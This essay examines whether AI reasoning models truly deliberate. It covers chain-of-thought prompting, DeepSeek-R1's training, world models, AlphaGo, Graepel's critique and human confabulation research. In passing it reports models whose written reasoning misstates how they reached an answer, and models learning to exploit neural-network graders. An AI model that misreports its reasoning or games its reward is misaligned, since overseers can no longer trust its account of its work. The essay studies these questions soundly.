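# Is the deliberation of AI reasoning models superficial and ungrounded?

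## What do reasoning models do when they deliberate, and what are they compared with?

A reasoning model is an AI system that writes intermediate text, sometimes many pages of it, before it gives an answer. The text reads like the notes of someone breaking a problem into parts, trying an approach, dropping it, checking a result and starting again. OpenAI's developer guide *Reasoning models* says this stage helps the models plan, inspect alternatives and solve harder problems that take many steps. Critics reply that the text only looks like deliberation. Deliberation means weighing options or hypotheses, and their consequences, before settling on an answer or an action. They argue that this requires an agent with its own understanding of the world in which those consequences would happen, and that a machine for producing text has no such understanding.

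### From predicting text to writing out steps

Every reasoning model starts as a language model, a neural network trained to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) from the text before it. Given the words "The capital of France is", the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, usually a probable one, adds it to the text and runs the network again on the longer text. A language model writes everything this way, including pages of apparent reasoning.

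The loop also explains why writing down intermediate results might help. The model bases each prediction only on the text so far, so once it has written a result, it can use that result in later predictions as if it had been part of the question.

In *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Wei, Wang and colleagues at Google (2022) showed how much better language models do when they write out intermediate steps. They put eight worked examples before each question. In one, Roger has 5 tennis balls and buys 2 cans of 3, and the answer explains that 2 cans of 3 make 6, and 5 + 6 = 11. The model was then given a new problem, about a cafeteria that has 23 apples, uses 20 and buys 6 more. It answered 27 when the examples gave only answers, but when they included the steps, it wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9. On a standard collection of school-level word problems,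 the method more than doubled the success rate of the largest models. The intermediate text has been called a "chain of thought" ever since, and researchers also call it a trace.

In 2022, Wei and colleagues ran two controls to find out where the gain came from. In one, the model wrote a row of dots before answering, which gave it extra computation but no content. In the other, it wrote its steps after the answer. In both, the model did about as well as it did with no steps, so the steps seemed to help only when they had content and came before the answer. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and scored worse than when they answered directly. Wei and colleagues left open what computation inside the network supports an answer.

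### How training turns a language model into a reasoning model

Worked examples in a prompt coax steps out of a model that has had no special training to produce them. A reasoning model goes through further training for exactly this purpose. The Chinese company DeepSeek described the process in detail in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), beginning with an experimental version named R1-Zero. Its training repeats four steps:

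1. The model receives a question, along with an instruction to write its reasoning between one pair of markers and its answer between another. It writes 16 separate attempts.
2. A program checks the final answer of each attempt. For mathematics it compares the answer with the known one, and for programming problems it runs the code on test cases.
3. Each attempt gets a score relative to the other 15: its reward, minus the average reward of the group, divided by the group's standard deviation.
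4. An update to the network makes the attempts that scored above average more likely in future, and those below average less likely. Two further terms in the formula keep any single update from changing the model too much.

Suppose 4 of the 16 attempts are right, and a right answer gets 1 and a wrong answer gets 0. The average is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, there is no difference to learn from. The score applies to the whole attempt, including both the trace and the answer.

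This method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. DeepSeek ran it for 10,400 rounds of 32 questions each. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The model also developed habits that DeepSeek had not written into the reward. Its traces grew to hundreds and then thousands of tokens and contained more passages that check a result or try another approach. At one point in training, the word "wait" suddenly became much more common in them.

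DeepSeek's researchers left the reasoning almost entirely out of the reward, because they suspected that human patterns of reasoning might limit what the model could discover, and they had seen models learn to exploit neural networks used as graders. A trace in which two mistakes cancel out therefore earns as much as a flawless one, and a careful trace with a slip in its last line earns nothing for its answer. In *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!*, Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2026) criticise the idea that the text amounts to thinking, but they agree with DeepSeek about how the training works. They describe the same loop as the general pattern for reasoning models and stress that it doesn't guarantee a correct trace. The training favours whatever text makes a right answer more likely, but it puts no direct pressure on the trace to be sound,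 or to be faithful, which is the field's word for a chain of thought that truly reports what led the model to its answer.

There are exceptions. DeepSeek rewarded R1-Zero for putting its reasoning between the right markers. R1-Zero's traces also mixed English and Chinese, so for the released model, R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, even though this slightly reduced performance. The safety grader evaluated R1's whole output, including the trace, while the helpfulness grader evaluated only the final part. DeepSeek also started R1's training with thousands of examples of reasoning in a conversational, human-sounding style. Some of the trace's resemblance to a person thinking aloud is therefore a design decision, and it is weak evidence for or against the claim that the model deliberates.

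DeepSeek's model shows its full reasoning trace, but most people who use a leading model never see one. Anthropic tells developers that the "thinking" text its Claude models display is a summary, never the raw chain of thought, and that some models don't show even the summary by default. OpenAI's *Better performance from reasoning models using the Responses API* describes the same practice and cites safety as the reason. According to Kambhampati and colleagues, Google also withholds the raw text, and all three companies do so for commercial reasons. Users who find the reasoning displayed by these companies' models shallow or deep are therefore judging a summary. Outside researchers who want to experiment on the trace itself mostly have to use models like DeepSeek's.

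### Deliberation that runs on a model of a world

Critics who say that something is missing from the deliberation of reasoning models usually compare it with a picture of real deliberation that predates modern computers. The psychologist Kenneth Craik set out this picture in *The Nature of Explanation* (1943), where he asked how an engineer can know that a bridge will hold without building it and sending a train across. Craik answered that the engineer translates the situation into symbols, works from those symbols to others, and translates the result back into a prediction about the bridge. He argued that an organism that carries a "small-scale model" of reality and of its own possible actions in its head can try out alternatives, pick the best and react to situations before they arise.

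Craik used "model" to mean anything that works in the same way as the process it imitates, in the respects that matter at the moment, even if it looks nothing like that process. Lord Kelvin's tide predictor, for example, was made of pulleys and levers, but it could forecast the water level because it combined oscillations the way the tides do. Craik took this and other machines of the day as proof that such prediction "is not unique to minds", though he granted that the mind's flexibility would be hard to imitate. He also counted words and numbers among the symbols a model can use, and remarked that paper lets people carry out calculations they could never do in their heads. Craik's account therefore leaves room for a machine that deliberates, including in writing, as long as its symbols change in step with the things they stand for.

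Present-day researchers call such a thing a world model, an internal representation that predicts how a situation changes, including what would follow from an action. *World Reasoning Arena* (2026), a set of tests by the PAN Team at Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence, gives the standard formula:

s′ ~ p(s′ | s, a)

Here s is the present state of the world, a is an action, and s′ is the next state. The model gives a probability for each possible next state, given the present state and the action, and ~ means that s′ is drawn from those probabilities. Feeding s′ back in with another action gives the state after that, and so on. To plan, an agent lists several sequences of actions, runs each one through the model, and chooses the sequence whose outcome comes closest to its goal. Considering several steps of consequences before choosing is called look-ahead.

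A language model also computes a probability for what comes next given what came before, so the two formulas look rather similar, but the language model's formula is about text. Researchers still disagree about whether a network can get very good at predicting text about the world without forming some model of the world, and there are experiments on both sides.

### AlphaGo and Move 37

AlphaGo, which Google DeepMind built to play the board game Go, is the clearest case of a machine deliberating in Craik's sense. A Go player has about 250 legal moves at each turn and a game lasts about 150 turns, so no computer can examine every line of play. *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (Silver, Huang and colleagues, 2016) describes how AlphaGo uses two neural networks to reduce the search. The policy network learned from 30 million positions to predict a human expert's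 next move, and was right 57% of the time. The value network learned to estimate who would win from a given position.

AlphaGo used both in a search tree, the branching record of moves and replies considered during look-ahead. Starting from the current position, the program followed a line of play into the tree, and at each point it took the move with the highest value of

Q(s, a) + u(s, a), where u(s, a) is proportional to P(s, a) / (1 + N(s, a)).

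P is the policy network's probability for the move, N is the number of times the search has already tried it, and Q is the average evaluation of the positions it has led to. At the end of each line of moves, AlphaGo evaluated the position in two ways, by using the value network to estimate it and by playing the game out quickly to the finish. It combined the two results and updated Q and N for every move in the line. After thousands of repetitions, it played the move the search had tried most often.

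In this formula, the prediction of human play influences the search most at the start and less as the search goes on. A move with a P of 0.0001 starts with a bonus 3,000 times smaller than that of a move with a P of 0.3, so the search will neglect it for a while. But the favoured move's bonus falls with every visit. If the search eventually tries the unlikely move and the positions beyond it look good, Q becomes the main reason the search keeps choosing it.

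Something like this happened in Seoul in March 2016, in the second game of AlphaGo's match against Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles. AlphaGo's policy network, which had learned to predict human experts' moves, gave the program's 37th move a 1 in 10,000 chance of being played by a human, by Google's figures. Hassabis (2026) recalls in *From games to biology and beyond* that professional commentators at first took the move for a mistake. About a hundred moves later, the stone was exactly where AlphaGo needed it. Lee said he had thought of the program as a mere machine for calculating probabilities until he saw that move, according to Google DeepMind's *AlphaGo* page. AlphaGo had selected the move through search and the evaluation of positions, despite the policy network's low estimate. Constantin (2026) reported in *Metis Reasoning* that Thore Graepel, who helped build AlphaGo, has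 since founded a company on the thesis that this part of the process is what deserves to be called reasoning.

AlphaGo is an awkward standard for reasoning models, partly because its choice depends on its deliberation by design. The program plays whichever move its search tried most. No comparable rule ties a reasoning model's answer to its trace, so researchers have to run experiments to find out whether the answer depends on the trace.

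The other feature is that DeepMind's programmers gave AlphaGo the rules of Go, as a function that returns the exact position after any legal move, so it did not have to learn how its world works. In the notation above, p(s′ | s, a) puts all its probability on a single next state, which is always the correct one. No such function exists for a hospital ward, a negotiation or a kitchen. If a reasoning model has a world model, it had to learn it in training, mostly from text. AlphaGo shows what look-ahead can do with a good world model, but little about how a system might acquire one.

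### Six claims inside one charge

Complaints that AI deliberation is superficial, or that it lacks any grip on the world, tend to run several claims together. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) brought doubts about the written steps to a general readership, but those doubts are only one part of the charge. It divides into six:

1. The text does not produce the answer, which the model reaches by some other route.
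2. The models write look-ahead but do not use it, so the consequences they describe make no difference to what they choose.
3. The reasoning fails on unfamiliar problems, those outside the training distribution, which differ in kind, length or form from the examples a model was trained on.
4. No world model lies behind the text, only knowledge of which words tend to follow which.
5. The words lack grounding, which is whatever makes a system's words or internal states be about things in the world.
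6. Experience and reflection do not shape action, so a model carries on much as before whatever has happened to it and whatever it has concluded.

Each of these six claims can be true or false without the others, so an experiment that refutes one doesn't necessarily refute the rest. A model might work out its answers in the text and still fail on any problem unlike those it trained on. It might contain an accurate model of a chessboard but write a trace that doesn't use it. AlphaGo had a perfect model of the game and used its look-ahead to choose moves, but it couldn't do anything outside Go.

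## Why do critics call this deliberation superficial, and would humans pass their test?

Thore Graepel, who helped build AlphaGo, is one of the harshest critics of reasoning models. He left Google DeepMind in the summer of 2026 and that autumn published an essay in MIT Technology Review, with a title warning readers not to be fooled because large language models don't reason. *AlphaGo核心作者：十年了，LLM还没学到那场棋局「神之一手」的精华* (2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, covers his argument in detail and the dispute it started on X.

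Graepel also has a commercial interest in these criticisms, because his new company, Metis Reasoning, is building an alternative to today's models. Butcher (2026) reported in *AlphaGo co-creator comes out of stealth with startup to kill hallucinations* that the company has a working prototype but has published no independent benchmarks. However, researchers with no stake in Metis make several of the same criticisms, and readers can check the arguments without trusting Graepel.

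### Graepel's three charges

Graepel's first complaint is that a language model, unlike a scientist, has no explicit record of what it believes. A scientist partway through an investigation can list the hypotheses she is still considering, her confidence in each, the evidence that bears on them and the questions that remain open. She revises the list as results come in, and a colleague can read it.

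He also objects that a model's knowledge and its reasoning are mixed together in the network's weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Nobody can look up one belief there, correct it, and leave the method of reasoning unchanged.

Graepel's remaining charge is that models often make up their explanations after the fact. A chain of thought looks like careful thinking, but he points to research in which models reached an answer one way and reported another. The company's white paper, *The Age of Reasoning*, gives a slightly different list of problems, which Constantin summarises as hallucination, reasoning that nobody can audit, and knowledge that nobody can inspect.

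AlphaGo is an example of what Graepel wants. After Move 37, an engineer could in principle have used the counts and averages stored in its search tree to see why the program preferred that move. A reasoning model can write "I'm fairly confident" in its trace, but its answer doesn't necessarily depend on those words.

AlphaGo only partly meets the standard, however. Its search was separate from its networks, but nearly all its knowledge of good and bad positions was in the networks' weights. The value network could estimate that Black had a 60% chance of winning without giving a reason. The explicit record covered the position on the board, but the knowledge used to evaluate that position was as opaque as a language model's.

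Critics also confuse whether a system deliberates with whether anyone else can check its deliberation. A chess player who silently works through ten moves has deliberated, even though she leaves no record. An engineer or a doctor has good reason to want a record, but its absence is a much stronger reason to limit trust in a system than to conclude that the system didn't weigh anything.

### Is a long chain of thought only long intuition?

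Graepel's claim about deliberation itself uses a distinction that the psychologist Daniel Kahneman made famous. System 1 is fast and intuitive, and System 2 is slow and methodical. Reese (2023), in *Just Like Your Brain, ChatGPT Solves Problems Better When It Slows Down*, applied the pair to chatbots and described them as fast by default. In Graepel's reading AlphaGo had both, since its networks supplied hunches and its search tested them. His case against reasoning models then runs as follows:

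1. A language model's next-token prediction is System 1, a fast completion of patterns.
2. A chain of thought is the same prediction process, repeated more times before the answer.
3. Repeating a System 1 process doesn't turn it into System 2. That takes a separate mechanism which tests the intuitions, as AlphaGo's search did.
4. So a chain of thought is extended intuition, and a larger or longer-running model will have more of the same.

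Educating Silicon's *System 3 thinking* (2025) starts from the same distinction but reaches the opposite conclusion. It treats ordinary language models as System 1 and argues that models such as OpenAI's o1 acquired System 2 when they began to use long chains of thought.

The disagreement is over the third step, which there are good reasons to doubt. Human System 2 seems to consist largely of System 1 steps. Someone multiplying 38 by 7 recalls that 8 × 7 is 56, keeps the 6, carries the 5, recalls that 3 × 7 is 21, and adds the 5 to get 26, which makes the answer 266. Each step is quick and nearly automatic. The calculation is deliberate because the steps come in a useful order and each can use earlier results. A chain of thought has that structure too, at least as written.

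*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) gives a mathematical result about the transformer, the type of network behind nearly all language models. A transformer that answers at once can solve only a restricted class of problems, roughly those that split into many small parts that can be done at the same time. If it can first write a number of intermediate tokens that grows polynomially with the length of the input, it can in principle solve every problem that an ordinary computer solves in polynomial time. Repeating the same step can therefore add a kind of computation that a single step lacks. The theorem shows that some setting of the weights could solve each of these problems, but it doesn't show that training would find that setting.

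Graepel's argument is stronger if he drops the word "intuition" and keeps the demand for a separate check. AlphaGo's programmers wrote the loop that compared moves, so the comparison always happened. In a reasoning model, the same network proposes an idea, evaluates it and decides whether to keep looking. If its evaluation has the same blind spot as its proposal, nothing else in the system will catch the mistake. Yann LeCun, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, praised the essay on similar grounds and said real reasoning must involve search.

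An earlier generation of AI researchers began with explicit reasoning and got stuck. The neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told Yascha Mounk that believers in symbolic AI, who gave machines facts and rules of logic, concentrated on deliberate reasoning and neglected intuition. Graepel doesn't want to go back to symbolic AI. He told Butcher that Metis combines neural networks with explicit knowledge, and he accepts that this approach is broadly "neuro-symbolic".

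### Mumbling to jog the memory

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies planning at Arizona State University, hypothesizes that the models are doing what he calls approximate retrieval instead of reasoning. He told Quanta Magazine that it lies between pattern matching and reasoning, but closer to pattern matching.

Kambhampati starts from the premise that a reasoning model is a language model with more training and no extra machinery. Given how language models learn, he thinks it implausible that one would write an accurate step-by-step description of its reasoning before giving a solution, because that is much harder than guessing the solution. He thinks the intermediate text instead changes the context for later predictions, so a page of related text can make a good answer more likely even if it isn't an argument for that answer. He compares this to a person mumbling words to jog their memory,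 where the choice of words hardly matters as long as they help the person remember something useful.

The hypothesis would explain his group's finding that swapping a model's correct traces for irrelevant ones did not hurt its results on a formal reasoning task. It would also explain the rapid progress in mathematics and programming, where a program can check the results. In those fields, a model can put together a plausible solution once it has seen enough examples of what good steps look like, and the checking gives it a clear signal to learn from. The hypothesis implies that a model should break down once a problem needs more steps than its training prepared it for, because it has learned what the steps look like but not the general procedure. Kambhampati calls that limit the inference horizon.

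The weakest part of the critic's argument is its premise about difficulty. Guessing the product of two six-digit numbers is far harder than writing out the multiplication, for a person or for a network. Wei and colleagues' control experiment also counts against the argument, because replacing the written steps with rows of dots didn't help. Researchers at New York University later got meaningless dots to work, so the evidence on whether the content of the steps matters depends on the task and the training.

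New mathematics poses a bigger difficulty. In May 2026 a general-purpose reasoning model from OpenAI solved the unit distance problem, a famous question about how many pairs among a given number of points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. No solution existed for the model to retrieve. Kambhampati can reply that the model retrieved pieces and combined them, but then he has to explain how it combined them. If it chose pieces that fit and discarded those that didn't, it is hard to say how this differs from reasoning.

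Kambhampati accepts that reasoning models' successes are real. "We are in wondrous times," he told Quanta Magazine. He doesn't consider his own case closed, but he adds that ordinary software often guides and verifies a model's output and deserves some of the credit. He objects that researchers and companies credit the models with abilities before anyone has shown where the results come from.

He has also long recognised that it is hard to tell remembering from working something out, in people as much as in machines. In an earlier post for Communications of the ACM, he used the interview question about why manhole covers are round as an example. The first candidates to hear it may have had to think, but today a good answer mostly shows that the candidate has studied lists of interview questions.

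### Names that assume the answer

Part of the dispute is about vocabulary. In *Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity* (1976), the computer scientist Drew McDermott mocked colleagues who gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND or GOAL. He called such names "wishful mnemonics". A programmer who calls the main loop UNDERSTAND has assumed what he needed to show, and may fool himself before anyone else. McDermott advised the programmer to call the loop G0034 and see whether he could convince anybody that G0034 did some part of understanding.

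Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, pointed the Quanta Magazine essayist to this passage, and the essay applies it to the terms "reasoning models", "chains of thought" and "thinking tokens". Kambhampati and colleagues follow the same policy when they write "intermediate tokens" for what companies call thinking. The advice is sound because names influence what people believe. When a product displays the word "Thinking" above a moving line of text, users see a description of the process before they have read any of the text.

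McDermott's test also applies to the critics' words, since "retrieval", "mumbling" and "intuition" all come from descriptions of human minds. Someone who says that a model only retrieves needs the same kind of evidence as someone who says that it reasons. Renaming a process G0034 removes the unsupported conclusion that its old name implied, but doesn't show what the process does.

### The case that it is reasoning anyway

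Sébastien Bubeck, a researcher at OpenAI, dismisses these criticisms. He told Quanta Magazine that the critical papers of 2025 were scientific only in "big, big air quotes". He attributed the failures that Apple's researchers had found to a quirk of training in now-obsolete models, and said that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. When asked whether the unit distance proof had relied on outside help, such as the proof-checking program Lean, he replied that the model reasons as a human would, and humans don't use Lean when they reason. He would rather discuss what the models can do than argue over why they can do it.

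Bubeck is right that a result about an old model may not hold for a new one, and everyone Quanta Magazine interviewed accepted this. The proof also shows that the model can find long, valid arguments that no one had found before, but it's weaker evidence that the model reasons like a human. Bubeck invited readers to look at the released chain of thought, but OpenAI had released only a summary, which two human experts had rewritten with the help of another OpenAI model. The summary lets readers check the mathematics but doesn't show how the model arrived at it.

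*Simulated Reasoning is Reasoning* (2026) defends the models more carefully, conceding much of the critics' case. It describes an older view in which reasoning moves from one stage of understanding to another by manipulating symbols. Language models instead imitate thinking out loud, test the lines of thought they produce, and try again. Because this solves many problems that call for reasoning, the paper concludes that symbolic reasoning was never necessary for solving them. It grants that the models lack grounding and common sense, and argues that this makes them brittle, meaning that they tend to fail abruptly when a problem changes a little.

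*On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) rejects that conclusion. It compares the definitions of reasoning that researchers use with the way language models are trained and generate text, and finds that they don't match. To make the point it treats a model as a finite-order Markov kernel, which means a fixed rule that takes the last k tokens and returns probabilities for the next one:

P(next token | last k tokens)

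Output that looks like reasoning then reflects statistical regularities in this rule. No explicit logical mechanism produces the output, so nothing guarantees that it will be consistent. The paper concludes that language models match statistical patterns and do not genuinely reason.

The part about guarantees is correct, but the rest doesn't follow from the formula, which describes only inputs and outputs. AlphaGo would fit the same description, because it took a board position and returned each move with some probability, yet it built a tree with thousands of branches to do so. Researchers have to look inside a language model's network or interfere with it to find out whether it does anything comparable.

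The two papers disagree less about the facts than their titles suggest. Both are compatible with the view that the models often reach correct conclusions through intermediate text, without any guarantee, and sometimes fail on easy variations. They differ on whether to call that reasoning. Experiments can measure reliability, which is what Tal Linzen, who works on language and computation at New York University and Google, wants from a system. He told Quanta Magazine that it should apply an algorithm reliably "regardless of whether you call [it] reasoning or not".

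### People fail the same charges

David Duvenaud, a machine learning professor at the University of Toronto, replied to Graepel's essay that all three charges are also true of humans, and asked whether he could count as able to reason by that standard. 机器之心 considered this the sharpest objection. If reasoning requires a record of beliefs that can be inspected, a clean division between knowledge and method, and true reports of how one reached a conclusion, then either people don't reason or the requirements are wrong.

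Psychologists have collected a lot of evidence supporting Duvenaud's view, and it is strongest on made-up explanations. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes an experiment in which 52 passers-by in a shop judged the quality of four identical pairs of nylon stockings laid out in a row. They preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. Asked for their reasons, nobody mentioned position, and when the experimenters suggested it, nearly everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

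Choosing between identical stockings takes little deliberation, but Nisbett and Wilson also discussed an older experiment by Norman Maier in which people had to solve a problem. Two cords hung from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other. The solution was to tie a weight to one cord and set it swinging. When people were stuck, Maier walked past and brushed a cord so that it moved, and many then found the answer within a minute. Most said that it had simply come to them. One, a psychology professor, described imagining monkeys swinging through trees. Some participants had first been given a useless hint, a weight twirled on a cord. They said this hint had helped them and denied that the moving cord had.

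Nisbett and Wilson argued that people in such cases cannot observe the process that produced their response, so they explain it using a theory about what would plausibly cause such a response. Their explanation is correct when the real cause happens to be a plausible one, so a correct explanation doesn't show that they observed the process. Critics of AI have described chains of thought in very similar terms.

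In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face was more attractive. Each person judged 15 pairs. In three of the trials, the experimenter used a conjuring trick to hand over the photograph the person had rejected, then asked why they had chosen it. People noticed 13% of the 354 swaps at the time, and no more than about 26% even when the researchers counted suspicions mentioned later. In the rest, people defended a choice they hadn't made, and some cited features that only the rejected face had, such as earrings. The explanations for swapped photographs were about as emotional, detailed and certain as those for real choices. The researchers named the effect choice blindness.

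Human knowledge and human reasoning are hard to separate too. Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the Conflict Between Logic and Belief in Syllogistic Reasoning*, asked people to judge only whether a conclusion followed from its premises. One argument was that no addictive things are inexpensive and some cigarettes are inexpensive, therefore some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow. People accepted invalid arguments 71% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 10% when it wasn't. They accepted valid arguments 89% of the time when the conclusion was believable and 56% when it wasn't.

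Nick Chater, a psychologist at Warwick Business School, doubts that people have an explicit record of their beliefs at all. In *The Mind Is Flat* (2018), he draws on reading experiments in which a computer tracks a person's gaze and displays real letters only in a small window around it, with x's everywhere else. Because real letters appear wherever they look, readers carry on normally and believe they are seeing a full page of text. Chater argues that people likewise compose their beliefs and motives when a question comes up, by adapting precedents, the traces of earlier thoughts. In his view, they do this so fast that they feel they are reading off beliefs and motives they already had.

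If Chater is right, "approximate retrieval" is a fair description of people as well. But his evidence that people are aware of little at any one moment is stronger than his evidence that they have little stored knowledge. Someone who walks through a dark kitchen without bumping into the table is using stored knowledge of the room, however she would describe it. People may improvise their explanations on top of stable, accurate knowledge, and the question is whether language models have such knowledge too.

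### Thinking aloud is different from explaining afterwards

The comparison with choice blindness is flawed because Johansson's participants gave their reasons after choosing, whereas a reasoning model writes its chain of thought before answering. The closer human parallel is a person who talks through a problem while working on it.

Ericsson and Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that such running commentary is far more trustworthy than an answer to "why did you do that?", because the speaker only voices what is already in mind and doesn't have to guess at causes. Fox, Ericsson and Best later combined 94 studies, with almost 3,500 participants, in *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (2011). They found that thinking aloud made no measurable difference to people's performance, but being told to explain or describe their thoughts did change it,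 usually for the better.

When people merely think aloud, their thinking would go on much the same without the words. A language model is less able to deliberate without writing, because it does a fixed amount of computation for each token and the text it has written is a large part of what it carries forward. The written words could therefore matter more to a model's deliberation than speech does to a person's, so it would be more serious for a model than for a person if the words contributed nothing.

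In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Kargupta, Li and colleagues (2025) looked for 28 elements of reasoning in 171,485 traces from 17 models and in 54 records of people thinking aloud. The elements came from cognitive science and included breaking a problem into parts, working backwards from the goal, forming abstractions and keeping track of what one knows. Models tended to work forward one step at a time and list surface features, while people used more abstraction and more often monitored their own progress. The gap was widest on ill-structured problems, such as dilemmas, which have no set procedure and no single right answer. Models also narrowed their approach on these problems, although the successful traces were more varied.

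This supports the word "superficial" in a fairly literal sense. In the same study, however, performance on complex problems rose by as much as 60% when a model was given an outline of the structure that successful traces had followed. The models could reason this way but didn't do so unprompted. The comparison used only 54 human records against more than 171,000 from models, and the models date from 2025. The method also counts what appears in the text, so it can't show whether a passage of self-monitoring changed the answer.

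### Pen, paper and the scientific method

Graepel answered Duvenaud that a person alone doesn't reason well either. People do much better with pen and paper, he said, and become excellent reasoners only by sticking to the scientific method. He argued that the process needs structure, because anyone who follows their stream of consciousness will fall for the usual biases. Duvenaud replied that giving language models similar tools should then produce real reasoning by Graepel's own definition, and asked whether that wasn't exactly what Graepel planned to do.

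It is quite close to what he plans to do. In the design that 机器之心 describes, the system keeps a record of what is confirmed, doubtful, ruled out or still open. Reasoning is a series of actions that change this record, such as drawing a conclusion, splitting up a problem or choosing the next experiment. Language models propose approaches, operate tools and help assess whether the evidence supports a statement. A separate judge rates each action by how much uncertainty it removes, and the record changes only when the evidence warrants it.

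The standard measure of uncertainty for a purpose like this is entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each hypothesis, and the sum is over all hypotheses. Suppose a machine has one of four equally likely faults, so the entropy is 2 bits. A test that divides the faults into two pairs leaves 1 bit whatever the result, so it removes 1 bit. A test for one particular fault identifies the fault a quarter of the time, and otherwise leaves three candidates, or about 1.58 bits. It removes only about 0.81 bits on average, so the system should run the test that divides the faults into pairs first.

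The calculation is easy once someone has listed the faults and their probabilities. In medicine or science, making that list is often the hardest part, and Metis's design would leave much of that work to neural networks with the flaws that Graepel complains about. The judge would need an independent way to recognise good evidence. Mathematics has one in Lean, which accepts a proof only if every step follows, but no program can check a diagnosis that way. A language model that writes its proofs in Lean already has an explicit record and a separate judge, so by Graepel's answer to Duvenaud the combined system should count as reasoning. Google DeepMind's AlphaProof Nexus works along these lines, and Quanta Magazine reports that much of the software around AI agents also guides and checks what the models produce.

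Another participant in the dispute on X said that writing on paper extends a person's working memory and leaves evidence that others can inspect, but doesn't create the ability to reason. This seems right, and it weakens Graepel's reply. If people must already be able to reason a little for paper to help them, then the structure it provides improves reasoning that was already there. The same would hold for a language model that does better with a proof checker.

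Another critic called the debate pointless, given how much the models can do. Graepel asked him whether they are reliable where nobody can verify the answer, whether they have produced a powerful new scientific theory, and whether he would let one decide his medical treatment. The critic conceded that the models still fell short, but he blamed current training methods and expected the problem to pass. Graepel thinks it calls for a different architecture. He told Butcher that more scaling "will never give you an auditable reasoning trace that you can actually ...".

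### What human failings excuse

Duvenaud's objection succeeds against the strong conclusion that language models don't reason. People misreport their reasons, mix what they know with what they infer from it, and keep no explicit record of their beliefs, yet they sometimes weigh options before they act. So a system could still deliberate even if Graepel's three charges against it were entirely true.

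People make similar mistakes, but that doesn't make the models reliable. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of language models, argues in Communications of the ACM's *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* that people sometimes forget to carry the one, but nobody would accept that mistake from a calculator. He wants AI to combine the strengths of humans and machines without reproducing human weaknesses. Mitchell told Quanta Magazine that her concern is trust, because a system that gets the right answer for the wrong reason may get the next one wrong.

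People have also spent centuries building safeguards against errors in their own reasoning. Doctors in drug trials aren't told which patients received the drug, because knowing could bias their judgement. Auditors check accountants' work, and a patient who doubts a diagnosis can ask a doctor who trained somewhere else. These safeguards suit the mistakes people make, and they work partly because different people make different mistakes. Copies of one language model are much more likely to make the same mistakes, so a second opinion from another copy is less useful than one from another doctor.

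## Does the written reasoning produce the answer?

Critics who call a chain of thought mere show may be making any of three separate complaints: that the text doesn't help the model, that it helps but its meaning doesn't matter, or that it misreports how the model reached its answer. Suppose a student copies a classmate's answer and fills in the working afterwards. The working didn't help him get the answer. Now suppose another student does the division himself but doesn't mention that a friend told him which method to use. He needed the working, but it is an incomplete account of how he got the answer.

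### Why extra tokens help

A transformer passes its input through a stack of layers, and each layer works on the results of the layers below it. Google's Gemma-2-9B uses the same 42 layers whether the question is trivial or very hard. A layer can do a very large number of operations at once, but an operation that needs the result of another has to happen in a higher layer. The number of layers therefore limits how many dependent steps the model can complete before it produces a token.

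Suppose someone hides a ball under one of five cups, swaps the cups in pairs a thousand times, and asks where the ball is. A model that reads the list of swaps and answers immediately has only a few dozen layers to work this out. If a standard conjecture in computer science holds, no fixed number of layers is enough for lists of every length. But if the model writes down the ball's position after each swap, that position becomes new input, and the model can use all its layers on the next swap.

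Merrill and Sabharwal also calculated what a transformer can do with traces shorter than the polynomially long ones in their theorem. For a list of length n, about log n intermediate tokens (roughly 10 for a thousand swaps) barely extend what the network can do. With a number of tokens proportional to n, it can simulate any machine that reads a list and tracks which of a fixed number of states it is in, as the cup problem requires. The proofs assume an idealised version of attention, the operation a transformer uses to read from earlier positions in the text.

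Current models behave roughly as this predicts. *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on logic problems about which things are in front of or behind others. The model solved 77.1% of them when it wrote no intermediate text, and its lowest reasoning setting raised that by 20.6 percentage points. On the largest problems in that comparison, it answered two equivalent versions consistently only 78% of the time at the low setting, but almost always at the medium and high settings.

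Extra text doesn't help with everything, though. It gives a model room to check numbers but doesn't ensure that the model checks them. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026) found that three Claude 4.5 models and Qwen3 32B hardly distinguished between sources with valid statistics and sources with impossible ones, and turning reasoning on didn't correct this.

### Dots in place of words

If a chain of thought helps only by providing room for computation, meaningless tokens should work just as well. Wei and colleagues (2022) tried dots and saw no benefit, and neither did Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*.

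Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, trained a tiny language model, with 34 million weights and 4 layers, to answer a question after a row of dots. Given a list of digit strings, it had to determine whether any three of them add up to zero in every position, counting only the last digit of each sum. In the list 05, 75, 22, 13, the last three do, because 7 + 2 + 1 = 10 and 5 + 2 + 3 = 10. The model was always right with dots between the list and the answer, but it failed without them, even after five times as much training.

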